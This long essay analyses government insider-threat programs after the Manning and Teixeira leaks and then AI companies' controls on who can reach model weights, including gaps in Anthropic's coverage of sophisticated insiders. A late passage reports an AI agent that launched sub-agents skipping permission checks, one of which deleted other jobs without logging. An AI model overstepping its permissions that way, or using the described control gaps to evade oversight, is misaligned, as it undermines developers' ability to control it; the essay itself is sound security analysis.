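- An Insider Threat Task Force, led by the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence, had a year to write minimum standards that would bind every agency. It became known as the National Insider Threat Task Force.

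The committee, its office and the task force had limited power over the agencies. They couldn't examine an agency's systems without first consulting the agency's head. The order also made its implementation subject to available funding and set no penalty for an agency that fell short of its requirements.

### The 2012 minimum standards

Obama issued the standards on 21 November 2012, about six weeks late, and gave agencies 180 days to set up their programs. The government didn't publish the details at the time, according to Federal News Network's *Obama issues agencies new policies for combating insider threats*. The full text later appeared in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011).

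The 26 standards cover six areas: the senior official, analysis and response, the program's staff, their access to records, network monitoring, and training for everyone with a clearance. The most useful requirement is probably that each agency combine its records about each person. Program staff must be able to get security files, polygraph reports, travel records, financial disclosures, disciplinary files, print logs, and reports of unauthorized removable media. They review these alongside data on the person's network activity.

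Manning's supervisors knew about the table incident, but the evidence of her searches and downloads was in network logs that they didn't see. A team that saw both would have had a much better chance of stopping her than any of her supervisors did. The standards also require an agency that uses another agency's network to agree with the provider on what suspicious behavior the provider will look for and how it will report what it finds. Such an agreement could have helped in 2010, when Manning, an Army analyst, was downloading from a State Department database.

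Everyone with a clearance must take training on insider threats within 30 days of starting work, and then every year. They also sign an agreement acknowledging that the agency may monitor their activity on its networks and use it against them. A banner on the network gives the same warning.

### What the monitoring records

A February 2014 directive defined user activity monitoring as the ability to observe and record what a person does "at any time, on any device accessing U.S. Government information". The National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* lists five capabilities that every agency should have. The software must log keystrokes, capture images of the screen, and collect the full content of applications, including emails and chats. It must also track a document even after someone renames or moves it, and link all of this to a specific user.

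These tools capture far more detail than investigators had about Manning. With them, investigators could have seen her start Wget and download the cables.

No agency has enough staff to read every keystroke of thousands of people, so software has to pick out unusual behavior by comparing each user's activity with a baseline, a record of what that user normally does. This works well for detecting someone who suddenly downloads a thousand times more than usual, but less well for someone who has always read widely, because browsing outside her job is part of her normal pattern. Manning's first search for Icelandic banking probably wouldn't have looked odd next to her other reading, though it would have stood out in a comparison with her assigned work.

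### Lawful whistleblowing

Section 7(e) bars the bodies and activities the order creates from seeking to "deter, detect, or mitigate disclosures" that are "lawful under and protected by" the whistleblower laws. Those laws can protect an employee who reports wrongdoing to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Manning's disclosures to WikiLeaks would not have qualified for that protection.

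The Federation of American Scientists' *WikiLeaks Prompts Stronger Safeguards for Classified Info* argued that tracking what people do online can hardly fail to deter or detect whistleblowers, even if it doesn't "seek" to. This seems right. Someone who collects documents to show an inspector general can look just like someone who collects them for WikiLeaks, at least until she hands them over. Software that records her screen will also record her complaint if she writes it at work. In answers that the Federation published, defense officials said they were counting on the monitoring to deter "willful mischief", and it probably also deters nervous employees with legitimate complaints.

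The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat* gives the official reply that the programs "target anomalous activities, not individuals", and that lawyers and civil liberties officials help to build in protections. The first point isn't very reassuring, because gathering evidence against one's own agency is fairly anomalous, and the monitoring data has to identify a specific user.

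The insider threat standards require agencies to train program staff in civil liberties law, review whether their programs are legal, and restrict who can see the monitoring data. But in 2023 auditors found that the Department of Energy had done neither the training nor the reviews. The standards also tell agencies to set up procedures for program staff to request sensitive information held by inspectors general, whom whistleblowers are supposed to be able to trust.

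The clause rules out a program designed to find lawful whistleblowers, and it gives an agency's lawyers a good reason to end an inquiry into one. An employee could not sue under it, because the order creates no rights that a court can enforce. She would have to rely on the whistleblower laws themselves. The clause also does little to keep monitoring from discouraging lawful disclosures, and nobody seems to know how many people the monitoring has discouraged. A way to reach the inspector general without using a monitored computer would probably help them more than the clause.

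### What the auditors found

Agencies had to have their programs in place by May 2013. The Defense Department didn't issue its policy until September 2014, according to *Insider Threats* (2015), an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

GAO looked at six parts of the Defense Department and found that two had met all the standards by January 2015. It didn't choose the six at random, so the proportion may have been different elsewhere. All six reported that they could monitor users on classified networks, but the monitoring varied greatly. Two were doing enhanced monitoring widely, one was trying it on a small group, and another two relied on a commercial application that the task force said didn't provide full monitoring. GAO doesn't name the application, but its description fits the department's Host Based Security System.

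Only three of the six had developed a baseline of normal activity. A Defense Department report had recommended developing one in April 2000, a decade before Manning's arrest.

The steering committee had meanwhile decided that lower-risk organizations could meet the standards less fully. Spending less on an office with three terminals and few secrets is sensible, but a small unit isn't necessarily low-risk if its computers connect to SIPRNet, as Manning's did.

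Progress stayed slow. In 2017 the Defense Department's inspector general concluded that "more progress is needed", according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon watchdog* (2017). When the National Insider Threat Task Force introduced an optional framework for more advanced programs in 2018, it acknowledged that many agencies were still working to meet the minimum standards. The task force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) still had a section on laying the foundations of a program.

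The most detailed audit covered the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. The department set up its program in 2014. Nine years later, it hadn't met seven of the 26 standards, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023). It wasn't monitoring all of its classified networks, and officials didn't know how many stand-alone classified networks it had. It hadn't produced an annual report on the program since the one for 2017.

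One cause was that the Department of Energy had split responsibility for the program between two offices, although the standards were meant to bring information together. The senior official worked in the security office, while the counterintelligence office ran the center that analyzed and responded to incidents. In March 2023, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* examined whether the department actually had one central center and made six recommendations.

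Independent reviewers had given Energy about 50 findings and recommendations since 2015. One reviewer, NASA, stopped its review in October 2021 because Energy had made so little progress on NASA's earlier recommendations.

Energy has since improved its program. In December 2024 it put the center under the senior official and gave its contractors clearer duties. By May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations. The two still open called for Energy to track the fixes that reviewers had asked for and work out what money, staff and technology the program needed. GAO was also still watching for any extra resources to help the program meet the minimum standards, which suggests that, nearly 13 years after the deadline, Energy still hadn't met them all.

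These audits mostly checked whether agencies had the required parts of a program. Those parts matter because an agency can't respond to alerts from a network it doesn't monitor. But an agency could meet all 26 standards and still miss a leaker. The 2023 leak was a more direct test of whether the programs could catch one.

### The task force in 2025 and 2026

The task force belongs to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which is itself a part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In September 2025 officials expected deep cuts to the center, according to Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025). A former senior official said that an earlier reorganization had replaced six senior directors and assistant directors with one acting director. A Senate intelligence bill for fiscal 2026 proposed moving the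 center to the FBI.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center has survived in some form. Its current website lists a permanent director, places the center under the Director of National Intelligence, and includes strengthening insider risk programs among its jobs, but doesn't mention the task force by name. The task force's old page on the center's site, *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF)*, is now an archive that nobody updates. Another archived page, ODNI's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) Mission*, lists training for 2026, so the work may well be continuing with less publicity. Still, agencies that took a decade to meet the standards with a task force checking on them seem unlikely to move faster with a weaker one.

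### Need-to-know after the order

The order doesn't mention need-to-know. It left in place the 1995 order that requires it, which hadn't kept Manning from the cables.

Officials intended to narrow access somewhat. On the day Obama signed the order, the White House's *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks* said the government would share information with everyone who "reasonably" needed it for their jobs, without undoing the progress in sharing since 2001. It also said agencies were introducing controls to match each user's access to their role. The Defense Department, at least, was introducing them slowly.

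The government set a binding standard and a deadline for monitoring, but none of the 26 standards limits what an ordinary user may read. The government evidently knew how to write such a limit, because the standards apply a rule much like need-to-know to the programs' own records, which only insider threat staff who need them for their duties may see.

The order therefore mainly added monitoring to wide access. That choice is reasonable because monitoring, unlike restriction, lets an analyst follow an unexpected lead without waiting for permission. A well-run program would very likely have noticed Wget within a day or two. But even in one day, Manning could have taken more cables than a limit of 500 a day would have allowed in a month. Restricting access would have protected the cables, at least, better than monitoring.

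The newest push to remove barriers to sharing mostly concerns unclassified records. President Trump's order of 20 March 2025, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, tells agencies to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records so they can find waste and fraud. Agencies had 30 days to rescind or change guidance that got in the way. For classified information, the order requires only a review of whether agencies classify too much, due within 45 days. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New executive order gives DOGE more control of agency records* read this review as a sign that a new order on classification might follow, but the 2009 order still set the rules in 2026. Less classification could make need-to-know easier to enforce, because officials would have fewer secrets to control access to.

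The intelligence agencies have been moving closer to what Congress asked for in 2004. In 2026 ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* described a new "zero trust" strategy, which protects each piece of data wherever it is stored instead of trusting everyone inside a network. If the agencies carry it out, a user who gets onto a classified network will still have to qualify for each set of data on it. The agencies will then have to decide who qualifies for what, a job that State and Defense each left to the other.

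## The Teixeira leak of 2023 as a test of the reforms

In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting classified intelligence on Discord, a chat service. No other known leak resembles Manning's as closely. Like Manning, Teixeira was junior, worked at night with little supervision, and carried material out of a secure building by hand. But by then the Defense Department had had more than twelve years to fix the weaknesses Manning exposed, and agencies were almost ten years past the deadline for setting up insider threat programs.

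Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024 to six counts of willfully retaining and transmitting national defense information. A federal judge sentenced him to 15 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. Manning had hoped to start a public debate about the wars, whereas the attorney general thought Teixeira was trying to impress anonymous friends on the internet.

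### Why a technician could read intelligence

Teixeira maintained and repaired the classified workstations that other members of the 102nd Intelligence Wing used at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. The job required a clearance for Top Secret and compartmented information, presumably because anyone who fixes such a machine may see what is on the screen. He received that clearance in 2021. He also had access to JWICS, the Top Secret network.

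It's much harder to see why Teixeira needed to read the intelligence. A technician has to log on and check that pages load, but could do that with a harmless test page. U.S. prosecutors wrote in the *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023) that from about February 2022 he opened hundreds of classified documents that had no bearing on his role, which they described as essentially IT support.

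The Air Force inspector general investigated the unit's working environment and compliance with policy separately from the criminal case, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit*. He found that people had confused access to a classified system with need-to-know. The unit gave its technicians regular intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The briefings were well meant, but they also encouraged the technicians to take an interest in intelligence they had no need to know.

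Compartmentation should have been the stronger barrier, since much of what Teixeira leaked was compartmented. But he had been given access to compartmented information so that he could do repairs, and nobody at the time treated permission to browse it as a separate matter. He told people on Discord that he covered Israel, Syria, Iran, China and both Koreas, and that what he gave them was "less than half of what's available". He was boasting, and he passed himself off as an intelligence worker, but the hundreds of documents he leaked suggest that he had a very wide choice.

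The background check didn't keep him out either. In March 2018 his high school suspended him after a classmate heard him talking about guns and Molotov cocktails, and the local police turned down his first application for a firearms card because of it. He applied again in 2020, citing his position of trust in the government, and eventually got his permit. Prosecutors suspected that he had deliberately left things out when he described himself to his clearance investigator. Even a full account would have suggested a risk of violence more than a risk of leaking.

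### Typing, then printing

The Justice Department dates the start of the leak to about January 2022. At first Teixeira typed what he had read into Discord. He later worried about being caught transcribing documents at work, according to an FBI agent's account of an interview with another Discord user (Lueckenhoff, in *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint*). So he began taking printed documents to the house he shared with his mother and stepfather and photographing them there. At his plea hearing, a prosecutor said Teixeira had "accessed and printed hundreds of classified documents", Good Morning America reported.

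Printing classified documents was easy. The inspector general found that three people worked the night shift, mainly to watch the heating and cooling system and answer the phones. For some tasks, one of them worked alone for hours in another part of the building. Nobody monitored print jobs, and the unit had no rules about what people could print.

Teixeira's lawyers described his audience as a small private online community. In May 2023 the U.S. government told the court that he had posted classified information to several Discord servers, or group chats, over many months. One server had at least 150 users at the time, and some of the people he shared with said they lived abroad and connected from foreign internet addresses.

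The photographs and other documents were on Discord for more than a month before the press and the government found them, according to Time. The typed messages had been there much longer. Another user reposted some of the photographs on a bigger server, they spread to other sites, and newspapers reported the leak on 6 April. The FBI arrested Teixeira a week later. By then he had been leaking for about fifteen months, compared with less than four months between Manning's first upload and her arrest. In both cases the government learned of the leaker from outside. Adrian Lamo turned Manning in, and Teixeira's online acquaintances let his documents spread.

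### What supervisors saw

Teixeira's superiors caught him acting suspiciously at least three times. In September 2022 they told him to stop taking notes in any form on classified intelligence. In October they ordered him to "cease-and-desist on any deep dives" into it. Early in 2023 someone again saw him viewing material unrelated to his duties. He kept his access even though his superiors recorded these incidents in memos, which prosecutors later gave to the court.

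The warnings had no visible effect on Teixeira. On 6 December 2022 he wrote on Discord that he was "breaking a ton of UD regs", meaning the rules on unauthorized disclosure, and added that he didn't care. He had completed training on those rules in March 2022 and did so again in March 2023, in the middle of the leak.

The inspector general found that a few people in the unit knew of as many as four incidents and deliberately withheld details from security officials for fear that the officials would overreact. If any of them had come forward, the officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. That seems right, because almost half of the leak came after the September warning. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the investigators found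 no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was disclosing anything.

Teixeira's supervisors had a much easier decision than Manning's did. The warnings about him concerned his handling of intelligence, not outbursts like Manning's, and he didn't need the intelligence for his job. The unit could have blocked him from the intelligence sites and let him keep fixing computers, with almost no disruption. Instead, his superiors gave him an order and relied on him to obey it.

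Their fear of an overreaction also had serious consequences for the unit. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and relieved the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). The Army had also taken action against 15 people after Manning's leak. The Air Force took the whole intelligence group off its mission, and eight months later other organizations were still doing its work. At sentencing, the judge told Teixeira it was "truly unfortunate" that others "did not do more to stop" him (Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*).

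### The controls of 2010 and 2023 compared

The restrictions on removable media look like the most successful of the reforms. Manning carried out about 740,000 documents on discs, while Teixeira posted images of hundreds of printed documents. Printing the diplomatic cables alone, at one page each, would take about 500 reams of paper, which nobody could get past a guard. But Teixeira wasn't trying to take a whole database, so his case doesn't show that the restrictions would have stopped him from doing so. A few hundred well-chosen pages can also do serious damage. Manning took nothing classified above Secret, whereas many of Teixeira's documents were Top Secret and described the ongoing war in Ukraine.

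Bulk copying had already happened again three years after Manning. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the National Security Agency in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of its documents. Administrators move files, make backups and fix other people's accounts, so they often have good reason to do what controls forbid to others, and a ban on copying to drives can't fully apply to them. The agency responded with a two-person rule that stopped administrators from doing certain things alone, and said it would cut their number by about 90 percent. Teixeira's job sounds similar to Snowden's, but he didn't need special technical privileges. He searched for reports and printed them, as an analyst might.

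The government could identify users better in 2023 than in 2010. The logs at Manning's trial mostly identified computers, while investigators could tie searches and documents to Teixeira himself. The FBI got his name from Discord's billing records and the interview with the other user, and the logs then supported the identification and helped investigators build a case. The leak is only an indirect test of the smart cards that the Defense Department introduced for the Secret network, SIPRNet. Like Manning, Teixeira used his own account, so stricter identity checks would not have kept him out.

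According to Lueckenhoff, one agency had records of documents that Teixeira had opened, and another could monitor certain searches on its networks. On 6 April, the day the leak made the news, Teixeira searched classified reporting for the word "leak". The government could therefore reconstruct his activity, as it had with Manning, but only after the documents were public. The 2012 standards were meant to get someone to review such records sooner.

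An alarm for unusual volume wouldn't have gone off, because hundreds of searches over fifteen months is at most two or three a day. The limit of 500 documents a day that could have kept most of the cables from leaking would have been useless here. Comparing Teixeira's activity with his own past might not have worked either, because he started browsing within months of getting his clearance. Comparing it with his job could have caught him. The software would have needed only a record that he was a technician and a rule that technicians don't normally read reports on troop movements. An alert on his printing would have helped too, and the 2012 standards already gave insider threat staff a right to see print logs.

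Supervision had improved on paper. Everyone had annual training, the wing had a security office, and supervisors knew where to report concerns about an airman. The person responsible for security in Manning's section apparently didn't do the job, but some people in Teixeira's unit understood their duty and chose not to do it, which more training probably won't fix. A supervisor who reports a likeable young airman may end the airman's career over what could be curiosity, and gets no credit if the report prevents a leak. People in the unit might have reported more if a first report had automatically led to a mild response, such as suspending the airman's access to intelligence sites for a month while someone checked the logs.

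Enforcement of need-to-know improved the least. In 2010 a private could read cables about Icelandic banks on the Secret network, and in 2022 an airman who repaired computers could read about the war in Ukraine on the Top Secret one. JWICS has fewer users than SIPRNet, and they have passed a stricter check, but once inside, Teixeira had much the same open access as Manning. The wing still hadn't limited access by role, which is difficult for a general intelligence analyst but about as easy as it can be for a technician.

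### What changed after 2023

Within days of the leak, Pentagon officials began cutting the lists of people who received daily intelligence briefings. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the under secretary for intelligence to lead a 45-day review of security across the department. He then told every part of the department to carry out the review's recommendations (Clark, 2023, *Austin directs DOD components to reinforce classified safeguards following security review*). DefenseScoop counted 14 new directives.

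A senior official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the review dealt with department-wide policy and didn't look into the details of Teixeira's case. Austin ordered the remedies on 30 June, more than five months before the Air Force published what had gone wrong in the unit. Some of them still fit the case. Austin wanted named officers to keep track of Top Secret material, which could make it harder to remove printouts. He also wanted equipment to detect phones and other electronic devices in secure rooms, which is sensible in general but doesn't address Teixeira's photographs, because he took them at home.

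Another finding was that low-level security managers lacked a consistent way to stay in touch with the agency that handles clearances. Fixing that would help only when a manager has information to pass on, and at Otis the supervisors did not pass it to the security managers.

The most relevant plan would create a joint office to oversee user monitoring on all the department's networks. Officials had 90 days to plan how to set it up, according to MeriTalk. One office could connect a technician's searches on one agency's system with his printing on another's, if it also knew what his job was. But the department had been promising better monitoring since 2011, and the new office would have to be up and running before it could warn anyone in Massachusetts about an airman.

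A senior official said there had been no "single point of failure". Several controls did fail at once, but the phrase makes the problem sound more complicated than it was. One report to the security office, or a block on technicians' access to intelligence sites, would probably have stopped most of the leak.

The reviewers also concluded that the department had no systemic problem protecting classified information and that the overwhelming majority of its people followed the rules. Yet they found steady growth in the number of secure facilities and the number of people with access, as Bertuca (2023) reported in *DOD working new information security policies following leak*. The first conclusion isn't very comforting, because almost everyone followed the rules in 2010 as well, and a single person who doesn't can do the damage. The growth is a more useful finding, because it means that access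 was still getting wider more than a decade after officials said it had gone too wide.

### Did any of it work?

Teixeira's case shows that the reforms did not prevent a junior person from reading widely outside his job and carrying the results home, which he did for over a year. It also shows fairly precisely which controls failed, but not how often they fail. Millions of people held clearances during those years, and the reforms may have stopped or discouraged dozens of them from leaking. A count of leaks would not include someone who thinks about copying a database but gives up when she finds that her disc drive doesn't work.

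Counting famous leaks also misses failures that stay secret. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all gave their material to people who made it public, but a spy who prints the same reports for a foreign government has every reason to stay quiet. A decade without a famous leak could therefore still include serious losses to espionage.

The audits of the Defense and Energy Departments found gaps in monitoring at much bigger organizations than the 102nd Intelligence Wing. That makes it hard to believe, though possible, that the wing was unusually careless and that most units would have stopped Teixeira in September. The Pentagon's inspector general also issued 55 reports between 2013 and 2023 with 690 recommendations on cybersecurity, physical security and the protection of information (DoD OIG (2023)). That total is a poor measure of how well secrets are protected, because it includes plenty of routine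 advice and an office that audits more will recommend more, but it still fits badly with the idea that the problem was limited to one unit.

Later cases give little evidence of whether the changes made after 2023 worked. In October 2024 Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, printed two Top Secret documents about Israeli plans to strike Iran, took them home and photographed them. The documents were online the next day. The FBI arrested him less than four weeks later, but he had been taking documents home since the spring. In January 2026 prosecutors charged a contractor's computer specialist in Maryland with unlawfully retaining classified information. They said records from a classified system showed him pasting screenshots of an intelligence report into another document and printing it in October 2025. He also allegedly passed information to a reporter, so it's unclear whether the monitoring first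 alerted investigators to him or only provided evidence once they were already looking.

If the accusations in the Maryland case are true, people at both workplaces could still take classified information out on paper, though investigators caught up with them faster than they had with Teixeira. Two cases from different employers can't establish a trend, and Austin's directives didn't apply to the CIA.

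The Defense Department could get better evidence without waiting for leaks. It could ask cleared volunteers at a random sample of units to search for reports unrelated to their jobs, print fifty of them and try to walk out, while an observer keeps the papers secure. It would then record how many volunteers were stopped and how long that took. It could test supervisors in a similar way. A volunteer would take notes he shouldn't, and an inspector would check whether the supervisor reported it to the security office.

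## Who may reach model weights inside AI companies

In September 2023, five months after Jack Teixeira's arrest, the AI company Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary promise to strengthen safeguards as its Claude models become more capable of causing harm. Under the policy, Anthropic has published an unusual amount about how it guards its model weights and which thieves it expects to stop. It doesn't claim it can stop staff who have access to the weights from stealing them.

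### The ASL-3 controls

The policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 security should stop most opportunistic thieves. At Level 3, or ASL-3, the company must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

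Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes in some detail four of the more than 100 new security controls. Of these, two-party control matters most for limiting insiders' access. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The employee must also give a reason, which Manning did not have to do to obtain a quarter of a million cables. The permission expires automatically.

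Much depends on the second person, as with the Pentagon's kiosks for moving files off SIPRNet. Anthropic doesn't explain who may approve a request, what counts as a good reason, or whether anyone watches what the employee does after approval. The obvious approver is a colleague on the same project, who understands the request but is probably the most inclined to say yes.

Anthropic also limits company laptops to programs it has approved, which mainly protects them from malware. A similar restriction would have stopped Manning from running WinRAR and Wget. It would do much less against an AI researcher, whose job is to write and run new code. The researcher could probably reproduce what Wget did in a few lines of code and run them on a research server instead of a laptop.

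Anthropic also tightened its control over changes to code. An employee who can't get permission to see the weights might instead alter the program that checks for permission. For the repositories that hold weights and security systems, the company requires extra reviews of some changes, makes particular teams responsible for the critical parts, and has programmers sign each change cryptographically. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

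Anthropic began to limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. It called these egress limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them over time until a thief would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out what data was already leaving its systems.

Anthropic's controls had exceptions. The company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps but didn't say how many there were. The number can matter a lot. The Pentagon's ban on writing to discs, for example, left about 50,000 machines exempt.

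Some of the company's earlier plans went further. In October 2024, Anthropic proposed several clearance levels for employees, separate permissions for each role, and compartments for different types of asset. These plans were non-binding and are still in its policy log (Anthropic, 2026). The restrictions would have covered training techniques as well as weights. Anthropic also planned research tools that wouldn't need direct access to the weights, and an insider threat program to encourage staff to report risks. The May 2025 account confirms that access depends on an employee's role, but doesn't mention clearance levels or the research tools.

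### Which insiders the standard covers

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy about which insiders the ASL-3 security standard does not cover. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" in its log. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

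Anthropic lists "internal employees" among the groups that ASL-3 covers, but a footnote excludes sophisticated insiders, the employees best placed to steal model weights. "Sophisticated" here refers only to access, so the term does not require training as a spy. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access, while a basic insider has neither kind of access.

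Under that definition, Manning was a sophisticated insider simply because the Army had given her an account on the network that held the files. Teixeira would also count, since he had access to JWICS. The military's closest equivalent to a basic insider would be a soldier without a SIPRNet account, who would have to break in or borrow someone else's login.

The exclusion covers every employee for whom two-party control exists, because anyone who can request access to weights is by definition a sophisticated insider. These employees still have to follow the rules, which may well stop many of them, but Anthropic doesn't claim to be highly protected against them.

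It's harder to find a good reason for the exclusion in the policy itself. Anthropic left out governments that specifically target the company, because it expected tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That makes sense for a government that steals the weights and keeps them. But an employee might get the weights published, as Manning did with her files, and amateurs would then have them, which ASL-3 is supposed to prevent.

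### The objection and the reply

Some critics thought that excluding sophisticated insiders undermined the rest of the standard, which still covers organized criminals. Criminal hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. The critics doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organized criminals if a large share of its technical staff count as sophisticated insiders.

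This objection is fair but probably a little too strong. A hacker with a stolen password would still need the employee's security key, an approved laptop and a colleague's approval. A disloyal employee already has the key and the laptop, and the colleague knows her. So a company could be well protected against hijacked accounts but still vulnerable to disloyal employees.

A dispute in November 2025 concerned access by people outside Anthropic. Claude runs in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires protection against theft by corporate espionage teams. One critic argued that a team backed by an executive at one of these companies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could easily extract the weights, which would put Anthropic in violation of its own policy. The critic estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of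 the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

A member of Anthropic's security staff replied that ASL-3 protections applied to cloud environments without exception, but wouldn't discuss particular partners. Another employee said the May revision had put the critic's scenario out of scope, since people at partner companies could be insiders too. The critic had asked several people about the policy, and none read it that way. They had expected the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, while the broader reading might cover 2,000 or 3,000.

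The employee doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to weights, and thought that more insiders worked at Anthropic than outside it. The employee conceded that they had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorized access to the weights, and that even after asking around they didn't know why the footnote referred to "systems that process" them. If the term has that narrower meaning, ASL-3 does cover a data center worker who can touch the machines but isn't authorized to access the weights. The employee believed that Anthropic was highly protected against such workers, but didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security.

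Whether that belief is right depends on the hardware. Amazon, for example, designs its servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in that design. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to machines have a long history of breaking into them. Neither side could settle the matter in public, because the company wouldn't describe its arrangements.

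The employee's case for leaving out people with authorized access was stronger. Such people are very hard to stop, and a company has its own commercial reasons to vet them and keep the group small. The employee was then mainly concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, most of whom don't have a contact at an AI company, so the remaining risk came mostly from insiders acting on their own initiative. Such cases may be rare, but Manning and Teixeira were both insiders of this kind, and both had passed the government's vetting.

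### What Anthropic published in 2026

The employee had promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic (2026) announced that version, 3.0, on 24 February as a complete rewrite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi took it to require protection against insiders. By that account, Anthropic also recommended that the whole industry protect weights from insiders up to and including the chief executive, and named Security Level 4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organization RAND.

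Anthropic described its actual security more modestly in its first *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, which said that ASL-3 was meant to withstand non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". Sophisticated insiders remained out of scope because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This is a better reason than any in the 2025 policy because the company admits that its defenses are the problem. The two documents are consistent if the policy sets a goal that the company hasn't reached. But the ambiguity remained because the definition still referred to anyone who could request access to "systems that process model weights".

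Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was the current version in December (Anthropic, 2026). The next risk report, published in August, still left sophisticated insiders out of scope, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that no leading AI developer could currently stop such insiders or the most capable government hackers.

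Anthropic also expected protecting model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing sites whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defenses. As the company makes Claude harder to misuse or copy through ordinary access, thieves have more reason to steal the weights.

Both risk reports list ten controls on weights, among them two-party control, the list of permitted software and the egress limits. Four of the others are below, and Anthropic had already named versions of the first three in 2025:

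- Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights.
- Accounts with special cloud privileges must log in again every hour.
- The cloud software blocks anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area.
- Sensitive operations fail if the request comes from an unapproved network location.

Most of these measures defend against someone with stolen credentials. An employee at her own desk with her own laptop would pass the checks on devices, logins and location. The company's main defenses against her are the second approver, the storage block, the egress limits, and software that looks for odd behavior in its logs. The storage block is the closest equivalent to the Pentagon's disc ban and has the advantage that the company can apply it centrally instead of machine by machine.

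It is unclear how well these controls work. rud.is noted that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls from the August report, without identifying which six. In February, Anthropic had already cut part of its description of two-party control, for public safety. Hiding weaknesses from thieves is reasonable, but in an April risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected organizations, Anthropic said that its technical employees in general could read the redacted text. If it did the same in August, the insiders it says it can't reliably stop could read about the weaknesses. One benefit is that staff with access can object to unnecessary secrecy, though a smaller group could probably do that.

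### Two failures of access control

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that contractors at firms that label data for the company had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. They could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but they could only send it questions, and nobody took any weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company learned of the incident from an outside tip in April. It then contained the problem within 90 minutes, but its own monitoring hadn't flagged it. The government likewise needed outsiders to find Manning and Teixeira.

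The other case involved an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. An employee gave the agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of those deleted many other jobs. According to rud.is, Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletions. The company believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but can't confirm this because neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents' activity was recorded.

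Nobody has suggested that these agents accessed any weights. But an agent generally works with the permissions of the person who starts it, so a rule about which employees have access also determines which agents do. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the company's defenses against its own models misbehaving. New controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. Monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive machines, a gap that auditors also repeatedly found at the Defense and Energy Departments.

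### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI described its research security rules in June 2024, and they resemble Anthropic's. More than one person must approve access to the storage that holds research models' weights, and access to sensitive resources can expire. The research environment can connect only to approved internet addresses. OpenAI didn't say which insiders it expected these measures to stop, so it's harder to tell what it thinks they achieve.

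The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had since tightened its internal secrecy, partly because it suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models. Under a practice called "information tenting", only staff admitted to a project could discuss it. People working on the model that became o1 had to check that a colleague had also been admitted to the project before discussing the model in a shared office. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI kept some of its technology on isolated computers and used fingerprint scans to control entry to certain rooms.

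This is compartmentation as the government uses the term, with people admitted by name. It mostly protects algorithmic insights, the methods for building a model, which an employee can memorize and take with her. It may do little to protect the weights, because someone admitted to the compartment may still have access to them, and someone outside it may run the servers that store them.

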